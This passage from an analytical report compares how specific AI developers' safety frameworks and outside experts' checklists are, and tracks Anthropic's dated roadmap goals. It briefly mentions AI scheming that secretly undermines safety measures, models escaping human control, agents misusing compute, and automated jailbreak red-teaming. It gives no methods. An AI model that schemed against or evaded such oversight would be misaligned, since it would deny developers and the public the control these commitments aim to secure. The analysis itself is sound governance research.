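| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it copied, for each criterion, the best provision found at any of the twelve companies. That score is 51%, almost three times the median.

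Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A score of 18% means that a framework falls far short of what a regulator might expect from an airline or a nuclear plant, not that 82% of its promises are vague.

### Where the wording is firm and where it is loose

Companies are most specific about security, which here means preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The best attainable score for security measures is 74%, and Amazon reaches it alone. Amazon spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standard (AES-256 GCM) and the certification level of its key management service (FIPS 140-2 Level 3). An auditor could check either item against a published standard. xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0%.

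For safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous requests, the best attainable score is only 40%. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may include". Anthropic described its safeguards in detail for one level of capability, but for the next level it mainly described the results they should achieve. No company gave a measurable standard, such as the authors' example of a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

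Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams can draw on decades of cybersecurity work, while people who design AI safeguards have no such precedent. This may explain why companies don't specify their filters in advance, but it doesn't explain all of the vagueness in their plans. A company that doesn't yet know which filter will work can still promise to publish how often testers get past the one it chooses.

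Banks have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so developers have many governance precedents to draw on. The best governance provisions together score 75%, the highest of the four groups, but the median is 20%. G42 names the four officers who sit on its governance board, and OpenAI describes an advisory group that reviews test results and recommends what to do about them. Most of the other companies could add similar details now, but nine of the twelve score 0% for an executive risk officer and seven score 0% for internal audit.

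Companies do better at explaining how they will decide whether to develop or release a model, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But these explanations can be incomplete. OpenAI, for example, states that its leadership "is responsible for all final decisions, including accepting residual risks". This identifies who is responsible for a release, but not which test result would have prevented it. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for quantifying the capabilities that would require stronger safeguards.

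The plans are even vaguer about risk tolerance, the most risk that a company is willing to accept. A complete statement gives both a harm and a probability, such as a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Meta scores highest of the twelve companies on this, with 22%. Some companies do quantify the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company gives the probability of such harm that it would accept. Readers can therefore tell what would count as a disaster, but not whether a chance of one in ten or one in a million would stop a release.

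Much of a framework's value depends on what the company will do if its safeguards prove inadequate. Four companies share the top score of 50% for their clauses on halting development, and the other eight score 25% or less. The four clauses differ greatly:

- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" when a model reached a threshold it calls Critical, but did not deal with withdrawing a model already in use.
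- Anthropic, in the May 2025 edition of its policy, committed to pausing the training of more capable models, with weaker wording about models it had already released.
- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so the existence of an equally dangerous rival model could remove the duty.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

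On the code sheet, OpenAI's verb would score 2 and xAI's would score 0. xAI could keep its promise without ever shutting anything down. A single percentage for all four clauses hides this difference, because a company can lose marks either for leaving out a case or for hedging the cases it covers.

### Good wording from outside the leading five

Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the five leading developers. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside this group scores highest. G42 leads on external audits, which it promises to hold every year, and NVIDIA leads on emergency procedures because it promises regular safety drills.

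The paper offers two explanations. The leading developers may have something to learn from the others, or companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The pause clauses count against the second explanation. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold is easiest to make when a company's models are nowhere near it, whereas an annual audit costs money whatever the models can do. Cohere, Naver and Magic should therefore have written the boldest pause clauses, but all four of the top-scoring ones came from leading developers. The paper does not test how well any of the companies carry out their promises, so the second explanation could still hold for some criteria.

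### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI's percentages measure coverage and firmness together. A company that made ten exact promises about hacking and none about anything else would score 0% on many criteria, and could rank below a company that wrote a vague paragraph on every subject. Someone who wants to know how specific a company's promises are has to go back to the quotations.

The scores also rate companies' published frameworks rather than their conduct, so a company can score well with a detailed framework it ignores, or badly with a short one despite strict internal rules. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results. The criteria don't assess whether a promise would work either, so a company can earn full marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

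One researcher first scored three of the groups, and a second scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This makes the scores more consistent across companies, but because two people didn't score each group independently, there is no kappa and no estimate of how often another team would agree.

Small gaps between companies' totals therefore mean little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 50% to 75% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three changes of that size could reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, or of Meta and Google DeepMind, since each pair is about one point apart. Bringing Anthropic down to the median would take about forty. The paper also contains some inconsistencies. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in the results and 42% in the discussion.

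G42's third place calls for particular caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the authors disclose. Even without favouritism, a company that took SaferAI's advice would tend to cover the points that SaferAI's researchers later looked for, because the criteria grew out of SaferAI's own ideas about risk management. This advantage may also have raised the peer ceiling a little, since G42 has the best score on several criteria.

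### A second ranking, from July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent comparison, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including safety frameworks. Only five of the nine also appear in SaferAI's study. Overall scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Company | SaferAI's score | Institute's grade for frameworks | Institute's overall score |
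|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |

The two rankings on frameworks differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same difference from an earlier edition of the index and attribute it to their scoring only explicit commitments. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta gained marks for describing in detail how an attack might unfold. The institute also counts published research and other evidence of good practice, which helps Google DeepMind overall.

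But Google DeepMind also comes out ahead in the institute's domain for frameworks, so the difference in scope can't be the whole explanation. The institute's reviewers credited Google DeepMind for matching its security measures to RAND's levels. They praised Meta's threat scenarios but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. The panel had no fixed weights, so each reviewer could decide how much such points mattered. The two companies were only one point apart in SaferAI's study, so slightly different priorities would be enough to change their order.

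The broad agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent. The institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely they agreed with one another.

The institute's grades also reflect more than wording, so the overall grade is a poor guide to how specific a company's plan is. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published frameworks, but each received a D− in that category, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. Both ranked higher overall than xAI, which has a framework but received an F for current harms.

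The index also shows that SaferAI's figures have dated quickly. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025, and the company has since dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's 50% score for its pause clause, and perhaps its narrow lead over OpenAI, therefore reflect a version of the policy that is no longer in force. Meta has also published a fuller framework with provisions on losing control of AI systems. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, and those are a better starting point than the paper for assessing current frameworks.

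### Essays and a target with a date

Companies' promises tend to be vaguer in essays and speeches than in frameworks. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all three attached heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on identical, verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first. The proposals also didn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

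OpenAI has been more definite about what it wants to build. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The table below scores this target, the promise in OpenAI's framework to halt development, and the three statements about pausing. The scores for those three statements are based on the institute's summaries and could change with the fuller wording.

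| Statement in short form | Act | Time | Test | Evidence | Lowest of the four | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI endorses the option to slow or pause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic endorses the option to slow or pause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI will halt development at a Critical threshold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
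| OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The statements about pausing fail on the test because nobody has said what would start a pause or who would judge, so a company that carried on could always reply that the conditions had not been met. They score 1 for evidence because the terms would have to be verifiable, so at least some outsiders could see whether a company had stopped.

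The capability target is the only statement in the table that outsiders could check even roughly. In April 2028, anyone can ask OpenAI whether it has an automated researcher, and a system that still needed a person to direct every experiment would clearly miss the target. But people may disagree about what counts as one, and OpenAI will probably hold most of the evidence.

OpenAI is exact about some of its safety commitments as well as about capabilities. Its promise to halt is a fairer comparison with its research target than a pause is, because a pause depends on rivals and governments, while the target depends mostly on the company. Parts of that promise are very exact. For AI that improves itself, OpenAI's framework sets a threshold at a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. An automated researcher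 is the kind of system that might cross it.

The promises from OpenAI's framework that Stelling and colleagues discuss depend on events, such as a model reaching a Critical capability, rather than on calendar dates. Events are the better trigger for a halt, because a promise to stop in March 2028 would be too late if the dangerous model arrived in 2027. But OpenAI didn't commit to alerting anyone when a model reached a Critical capability, so its promise to halt scores 0 for evidence despite its firm verb and defined threshold. A clause that lets the company judge its safeguards against competitors' practices weakens the promise further.

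A company can, however, set dates for its preparations for that event. OpenAI described in detail the security measures it would need at its High threshold, but not those it would need at Critical, the next threshold up. It also said that it intended to develop ways of showing that a very capable model would not escape human control, but it did not explain how. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these had to be ready before such a model existed. A deadline for either piece of work, some months before March 2028, would let outsiders see whether safety work was keeping pace with the company's research schedule. Anthropic has published deadlines of this kind for the security goals in its roadmap.

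The timing matters even more because an automated researcher could work inside OpenAI long before any public release. Of the nine companies in the institute's index, only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing relates to internal use. It said that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Even a precisely worded promise to test before release would not cover that period.

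## How specific outside researchers' checklists are

Outside researchers can't stop a developer from releasing a model, but they can say exactly what they think the developer should do before release. Because they have no business to protect, their checklists might describe actions more concretely than company plans do, though they might seldom give dates, since outsiders don't know a company's schedule. Coding the checklists can test both expectations.

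### Fifty statements that most experts accepted

An early list came from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI. Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts 50 statements about what "AGI labs", the companies trying to build AGI, should do. They received 51 replies, 25 from people who worked at such labs. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every statement had a positive average, and the average over all 50 was 1.39.

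Twenty of the 50 statements were optional, and only 36 to 39 of the 51 experts answered each of those. The least popular statement, that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models, had 42% agreement.

Broad wording probably made agreement easier, as Schuett and colleagues themselves suspect. For example, 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Someone who would stop at the next model and someone who would stop only at a model able to shut down a power grid could both tick "strongly agree", because each could decide what "sufficiently" meant. None of the 50 statements has a date. Fourteen use "before", "after" or "if" to tie an action to an event, and in nine of those the event is the deployment of a model. Schuett and colleagues add that some respondents may have been thinking of the next year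 or two and others of the approach of AGI. They still consider the broad wording an advantage, because other people can work out the details of practices that already have support.

The results don't show how much the wording mattered. Vague words appear in both more and less popular statements. 98% of respondents agreed that labs should set "appropriate safety restrictions", but only 73% agreed that they should notify "appropriate state actors" before deployment. A fairly concrete statement, that labs should commission outside teams to attack their models before release, also reached 98%. The subject of a statement evidently mattered too. When the survey named two risk management frameworks, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know", but perhaps only because they hadn't heard of the frameworks. To isolate the effect of wording, a survey would have to give half its respondents a vague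 version of each statement and the other half an exact one.

A broadly worded letter about automated AI research attracted many more signatures in July 2026. Over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request set no length for a delay, so people who wanted three months and people who wanted ten years could both sign it.

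### Counting acts, dates, tests and evidence

Two later posts are more concrete. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, lists steps that he thinks a responsible company should take whatever its rivals do. He calls his ideas rough and concedes that some of the actions "are not fully specified". *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, describes a plan for a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and won't accept a delay of more than three months. He divides the plan into six measures he considers absolutely required and four he considers less urgent.

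The table below also covers *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who wrote it in his own name while working at Anthropic. The counts are this reference's own reading, without a second coder to check them. They follow these rules:

- Each heading that introduces recommendations is one item. Background sections, readers' comments and footnoted lists of extra ideas don't count.
- An item has an act if at least one recommendation under the heading describes something a stranger could recognise.
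- A date is a calendar date. A trigger is an event or a level of capability, even one with blurred edges. "As fast as possible" is neither.
- An item has a test if people with the same information would agree on whether a company had done what the author recommends.
- An item has outside evidence if the company would have to publish something or show it to someone outside.

| List | Items | Act | Date | Trigger | Test | Outside evidence | All four |
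|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | 10 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Hobbhahn | 10 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Bowman | 25 | 14 | 0 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The last column counts items with an act, a test, outside evidence, and either a date or a trigger. Each heading counts as one item. The code sheet's rule is to split items at the verbs, but these checklists use loose paragraphs full of "e.g." and "maybe", which two coders would probably split very differently. Counting by heading favours long items, since a single exact sentence earns credit for the whole item.

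Some items were hard to classify, and another reader could easily differ by one or two on several of these counts. Stein-Perlman's item on letting staff share their views names no specific act, because "encourage" could mean anything from hosting public debates to not dismissing people who speak up. Hobbhahn thinks every developer should have "a full team" to build monitors for its models, but the item gives no test because he doesn't say how large a full team is.

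Stein-Perlman is most exact about security. He wants companies to be able to protect their models' weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable states. In a footnote, he defines "able" as being able to put the protection in place within about three months, while spending no more than about $10 billion plus $10 billion a year and slowing research by no more than about 75%. He thinks AI that can massively speed up research could plausibly appear as early as 2027, and if so, companies should plan to have this ability before 2027. This is the only action with a calendar date in the twenty items by Stein-Perlman and Hobbhahn.

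Hobbhahn wants companies to secure their weights to at least level 4 on RAND's scale by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, which he expects in 2027. This implied deadline will move if the technology comes early or late, which is sensible for a safeguard but makes the deadline harder for outsiders to watch. He would also accept a model costing twice as much to run in normal use, and up to five times as much when the stakes are high, to keep its written reasoning understandable and true to the real causes of its actions.

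Stein-Perlman and Hobbhahn differ most on evidence. The company would publish something or show it to an outsider in eight of Stein-Perlman's ten items and in three of Hobbhahn's. Hobbhahn wants companies to publish detailed safety plans for governments, academics and civil society to criticise, but nothing in his security item would let an outsider see whether a company had reached level 4.

### Newer lists and a change of audience

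Recent authors have written for governments as well as developers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) contains four recommendations for developers, which apply once AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development". In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group calls this scenario, known as Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In August, IFP published 23 recommendations, many for the US government.

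The next table shows scores for four recommendations from these texts on the code sheet's scale of 0 to 2. The scores again apply only to the short form.

| Recommendation in short form | Act | Time | Test | Evidence | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should thoroughly understand how they train and test their AI, even once AI does much of the work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers should have robust tools to detect AI agents egregiously misusing computing power | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
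| The US should develop guidelines with China for managing rapid gains in AI | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The US and China should agree a verified deal that delays superintelligence to 2040 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows come from *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, the third from IFP and the last from *AI 2040*. The words "thoroughly", "robust" and "egregiously" are as vague as anything in a company framework, so a checklist written by outside researchers isn't necessarily exact.

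*AI 2040* has a date partly because it is a year-by-year scenario, which has to place events in particular years. The date marks the end of a delay that two governments would have to negotiate, and it gives no individual company a near-term task. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists more transparency from AI companies among the proposal's aims, but a developer could do little with that without knowing how much more is needed and by when.

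Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, from January 2025, contains a plan for Magma, an imagined responsible developer. It suggests how Magma might divide its limited resources between goals over time. This order of priorities is useful for planning, but a company could follow it and still start too late.

### Bowman's checklist

Bowman led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote *The Checklist*. He drew on discussions throughout the company and published with its permission, but he warns that "nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic". He groups his goals into chapters by how capable the company's best models are. Most of the goals belong to the period before transformative AI, which he defines as AI able to replace people in any job that can be done remotely. All 25 items therefore have a rough trigger, though Bowman says he takes the goals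 more seriously than the division into chapters.

His list is worded more like a company plan than the other two posts are. Of his 25 items, 14 (56%) describe a recognisable act, compared with 17 of the 20 items (85%) by Stein-Perlman and Hobbhahn. Many of his headings describe a result without setting a standard for it, such as "Largely Solving Alignment Fine-Tuning for Early TAI" or a scaling policy that is "Adequate and Well-Calibrated". His item on preparing to pause development stresses how costly a pause could be but doesn't include any preparations, such as a cash reserve or a clause in customers' contracts. He also calls staying close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints, "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter. Neither of the other two posts includes this goal.

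Bowman is more like an outsider in what he admits about Anthropic's policy. He proposes a "LeCun Test" for scaling policies, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In the test, another developer adopts a copy of the policy as binding and puts someone in charge who thinks most worries about AGI are nonsense. If the policy is well written, the developer should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way everyone can see. Bowman doubts that Anthropic's policy can pass unless the company commits to deferring to outside organisations on important safety decisions, and he says suitable organisations have yet to emerge.

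### Company and outside wording compared

The next table compares the three kinds of text on outside audits, publishing test results, and what a company does when a model reaches a dangerous capability. The company rows are shortened promises from Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's safety framework.

| Matter | Source | Statement in short form | Act | Time | Test | Evidence | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
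| Audit | Anthropic | An outside party reviews, about once a year, whether the company followed its main procedures | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Audit | Bowman | The company commits to deferring to named outside organisations once they are competent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Audit | Stein-Perlman | By the time AI can triple the rate of research, auditors publish summaries with an overall risk estimate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
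| Results | Anthropic | The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Results | Bowman | The public can see evidence that the company met its safety bar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Results | Stein-Perlman | The company publishes its tests for dangerous capabilities and their results | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Trigger | OpenAI | The company halts development at a Critical threshold | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
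| Trigger | Bowman | The company pauses if it can't demonstrably reduce the risk | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | Hobbhahn | Security reaches level 4 by the time AI can replace a top researcher | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic is clearer about when audits would happen, while Stein-Perlman is clearer about what the public would learn from them. He wants the auditors' summaries to cover the risk estimate, how well the company is doing, the main problems and the auditors' own uncertainties. Anthropic doesn't commit to publishing its reviewer's findings. But Stein-Perlman's trigger has the same flaw that Anthropic found in version 3.0 of its own policy, because tripling the rate of research could mean three times as much progress or three times as much work.

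Anthropic's promise to publish results is easier to check because it gives an interval, while Stein-Perlman wants companies to run their tests before release but doesn't say when they should publish the results. The 2023 survey also includes a statement on publishing internal risk assessments, with an exception where this would "unduly reveal proprietary information" or create significant risk. The signatories of the Seoul commitments gave themselves a similar exception.

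OpenAI's trigger is easier to check than Hobbhahn's. OpenAI defines its threshold for self-improving AI with a multiple, a baseline year and a duration, whereas informed people could disagree for months about whether an AI had met Hobbhahn's trigger of replacing a top researcher. Hobbhahn has the better test of security because he uses RAND's levels, a published standard that OpenAI didn't write. Neither statement obliges the company to tell anyone when a model reaches the trigger. Stein-Perlman asks for disclosure of a different event. If a company catches its AI scheming, meaning that it behaves safely while secretly undermining safety measures, he wants the company to "tell everyone" and either pause deployment or tighten its controls.

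The expectation about dates holds up well. Stein-Perlman and Hobbhahn include one calendar date in twenty items, Bowman includes none in 25, and the survey has none in its 50 statements. Anthropic's roadmap alone had five dated goals in October 2026. The expectation about acts only partly holds. Stein-Perlman and Hobbhahn describe acts more often than Bowman does, but on these three matters the companies' acts are just as recognisable. However, the company rows are among the firmer promises in the companies' documents, so a random sample would probably look worse.

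### Whether outsiders can be precise for free

Outside researchers can be exact at less risk than companies can. If the security turns out to cost twice Stein-Perlman's $10 billion, he loses a little credibility, but a company that had promised to spend no more than that would have to break its promise or go without the security. Because outside researchers don't have to carry out their own demands, they may also ask for the impossible, and readers learn very little about a company from its failure to meet such a demand.

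Hobbhahn's plan gives this objection some support. He wrote that omitting any of his first six measures would very likely be catastrophic. In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a reader replied that one of them was only a second line of defence, so omitting it need not lead to disaster if the first line worked. Hobbhahn agreed, and said he should have written that omitting it would exceed the risk he was willing to take. He could correct the claim in a sentence, which would have been more awkward for a company with the same claim in its framework.

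Hobbhahn also admits that the safety culture he wants is probably impossible to reach on short timelines, and that a company unwilling to wait more than three months may not accept the drawbacks of understandable reasoning either. Whether *AI 2040* is feasible depends even more on other people. A reader commented under AI Futures Project's announcement that the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race with China.

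Bowman, who worked for a company that would have to follow such rules, is more wary of detail. He writes that a company will earn less trust if its rules are too vague, but that if they are too detailed too early, it may misjudge which work is important and commit itself to "needless costly busywork". Outside researchers risk the same misjudgement, but they wouldn't have to do the unnecessary work themselves.

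Some outside authors limit the costs they would impose, as Stein-Perlman does with a ceiling on spending. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion, sets five conditions for the proposals on IFP's list. One is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely. This makes the proposals easier to accept but doesn't make them exact. For example, the proposal for guidelines with China has no deadline.

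The 2023 survey doesn't show whether people are more reluctant to endorse measures that would burden them. Respondents from AGI labs answered anonymously and for themselves, so agreeing placed as little burden on them as on the academics. They agreed with the statements more than the academics did (averages of 1.54 and 1.16). They were less supportive of pausing than everyone else (1.4 compared with 1.9), but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

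The main reply to the objection is that a precise demand, whoever wrote it, gives readers a standard to measure companies by, which a general call to take security seriously would not. For example, Hobbhahn demands level 4 security, and Anthropic recommends roughly the same level to the industry, so a reader can ask how far Anthropic's own plans fall short of it. Stein-Perlman's deadline is the end of 2026, while Anthropic's broadest security goal is due by July 2027. The two don't describe the same work, but a reader can ask Anthropic whether meeting its goal would let it put the stronger protection in place within three months.

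An exact demand can be useful even when it is too high, because the company can respond with its own figures. If a company said the protection would take a year and cost $30 billion, outsiders could examine that estimate and Stein-Perlman could revise his. But when a company doesn't meet a demand, the demand may be wrong. Readers need the author's reasons as well as the numbers to judge this, and Stein-Perlman says he mostly doesn't justify his recommendations.

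## Whether dated promises were kept

Checklists written by people outside the companies contain almost no dates, so nearly all the dated promises worth following come from the companies themselves. Checking whether a company kept a promise requires a record that somebody started before the deadline, because companies edit their plans and remove goals they consider finished.

### Keeping a ledger

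A promise ledger is a table with a row for each promise. The investigator fills in the first two entries when the company makes the promise, and the others as news arrives:

- the original wording, copied in full;
- the due date or trigger;
- each later edit, with its date and the company's reason for it;
- the result, such as kept, kept late, partly kept, missed, dropped, not yet due or no public evidence;
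- who judged the result;
- what evidence a member of the public can see.

A promise's original wording is the easiest part of the record to lose. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic dropped a 2023 promise without explicitly flagging the change in its main version history, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

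The result should include the date the company acted and the date it announced that it had. If the investigator disagrees with the company's verdict on whether it kept the promise, the ledger should include both verdicts.

### Anthropic's roadmap from February to October 2026

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a good place to check whether dated promises were kept, because the company logs changes to the roadmap and archives the old wording. Anthropic introduced the roadmap with version 3.0 of its scaling policy. The company set eight dated goals in February 2026, and by 19 October it had closed five of them and added two. The table splits the goal on security projects into its stages and includes one of the new goals.

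| Goal | First due date | Later edits | Anthropic's verdict | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed 29 March | Notices on the roadmap; the report is internal |
| Choose one to three security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Completed "by April 2nd" | Descriptions of two projects |
| Secure research environment, phase 1 | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved" | A short description |
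| Prototype of provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Renamed on completion | Achieved | A short description |
| Policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | None | Fulfilled, declared 8 July | The whole document |
| Alignment with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One deadline reworded in July | Retired 19 October | The Constitution, model reports and a summary |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | None | Completed 6 October 2026 | Summary results |
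| Proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Open on 24 November | None yet |

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties Anthropic had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each made up of one of eight questions and one of three generations of filters. The system tied with the best human submission in one pair and beat it in the other 23. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

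This is strong evidence, but it doesn't cover the whole goal. The original wording included chemical weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. Comparing the system with the best human submission on each question is a reasonable way to measure what the participants could do together, but it doesn't show whether they found a greater variety of jailbreaks than the system. Anthropic plans a longer post on the results but has not given a date.

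The policy goal is the easiest to check because it was a promise to publish something. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, so it met the deadline. On 8 July, a week after the deadline, Anthropic announced that the framework fulfilled the goal.

Anthropic promised "ambitious" proposals for managing the industry's risks "globally", and it is harder to say whether the framework fits that description. The framework is specific. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Indian Express considers it aimed mainly at the US government, though other countries could adopt many of its ideas. The goal includes no test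 of whether that is global enough.

Anthropic finished its report on data retention three days early and sent it to the company's leaders. On 5 May, within the six weeks allowed, it announced that it would not set a follow-on goal, because it had already begun a major project on data retention and thought other internal processes would keep the work moving. The goal's detailed wording permitted this, but its summary had said that Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on its analysis, with no option to decline. A coder should record both wordings, since Anthropic kept the promise as detailed but not as summarized. The company also said it would explain its thinking on data retention publicly, but it set no date.

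### A delay and a missing part

Dates were most revealing for the security projects. In the first, Anthropic planned to simulate on a very small scale how its work would run under extreme security. Phase 1, an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It said it was putting the resources into its broader security goal for July 2027, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. The decision may well have been right, and recording a delay of four and a half months in a ledger need not imply bad faith.

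On 19 October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments and an inventory of controls, but it "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls", which the original description had included. This omission arguably means the promise was only partly kept. However, only phase 1 had a deadline, and it required an inventory and an analysis rather than any physical controls. Even for phase 1, outsiders can't fully check the result, because the announcement included no figures for costs or timelines.

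The second project was a prototype of "provable inference", a technique for proving that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights, so that the company would notice if an attacker had altered the model. Anthropic reports that its prototype runs on live traffic and has caught one harmless glitch. It now calls the technique "inference verification" because, it says, there are several ways to achieve high assurance. The description is too short for an outsider to tell whether the prototype proves where an output came from or only makes a false match unlikely.

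### A goal retired after its deadline

Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants its models to behave. The alignment goal, due on 1 October, combined several promises about following it. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the deadline, and "retired" doesn't tell a reader whether the company had met it. Splitting the goal into separate acts gives a clearer picture:

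- Anthropic reports that it kept the public Constitution up to date.
- It included interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments of recent models.
- It tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended".
- It ran an oversight process on a sample of its training data, then stopped doing so routinely.

Anthropic stopped the oversight process because it had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun flagged nothing either. Dropping a redundant check can be sensible, but a weak check may also find nothing. Anthropic didn't say how large the sample was or whether it had tested the process by planting known problems.

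The original wording also makes it debatable whether Anthropic broke this promise. "We will run an oversight process over a representative sample" could describe a single exercise, which Anthropic carried out, or a standing practice, which it abandoned. The second reading fits better, because Anthropic said its immediate goal was to establish the process for its main models.

Anthropic had also stated how confident it was of meeting several of its goals. It had high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that didn't involve interpretability, and moderate confidence in the parts that did. It delivered the interpretability work but fell short on the tests with misaligned models. It also had only moderate confidence in the automated red-teaming, which it finished early. These are too few cases to judge the company's forecasting, but readers could judge it after a few years from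 a ledger that records confidence.

### Goals still open

Anthropic promised to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators, including who pays them, what they can see and how to protect their independence. The goal was still open on 24 November, so the ledger lists it as "not yet due". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees already have office space at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. These arrangements could inform the proposal, but they wouldn't fulfil the promise to publish one.

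The other new policy goal, on the pace of AI development, is due on 15 January 2027. It is much harder to miss because Anthropic can meet it by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided not to publish one.

In October, Anthropic also added data centre security and platform security to its list of improvements for July 2027. The company aims to achieve "a strong majority" of that list, so the additions change how much it has to do. Anyone who checks the goal in July 2027 will need both versions of the list.

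### Anthropic as its own judge

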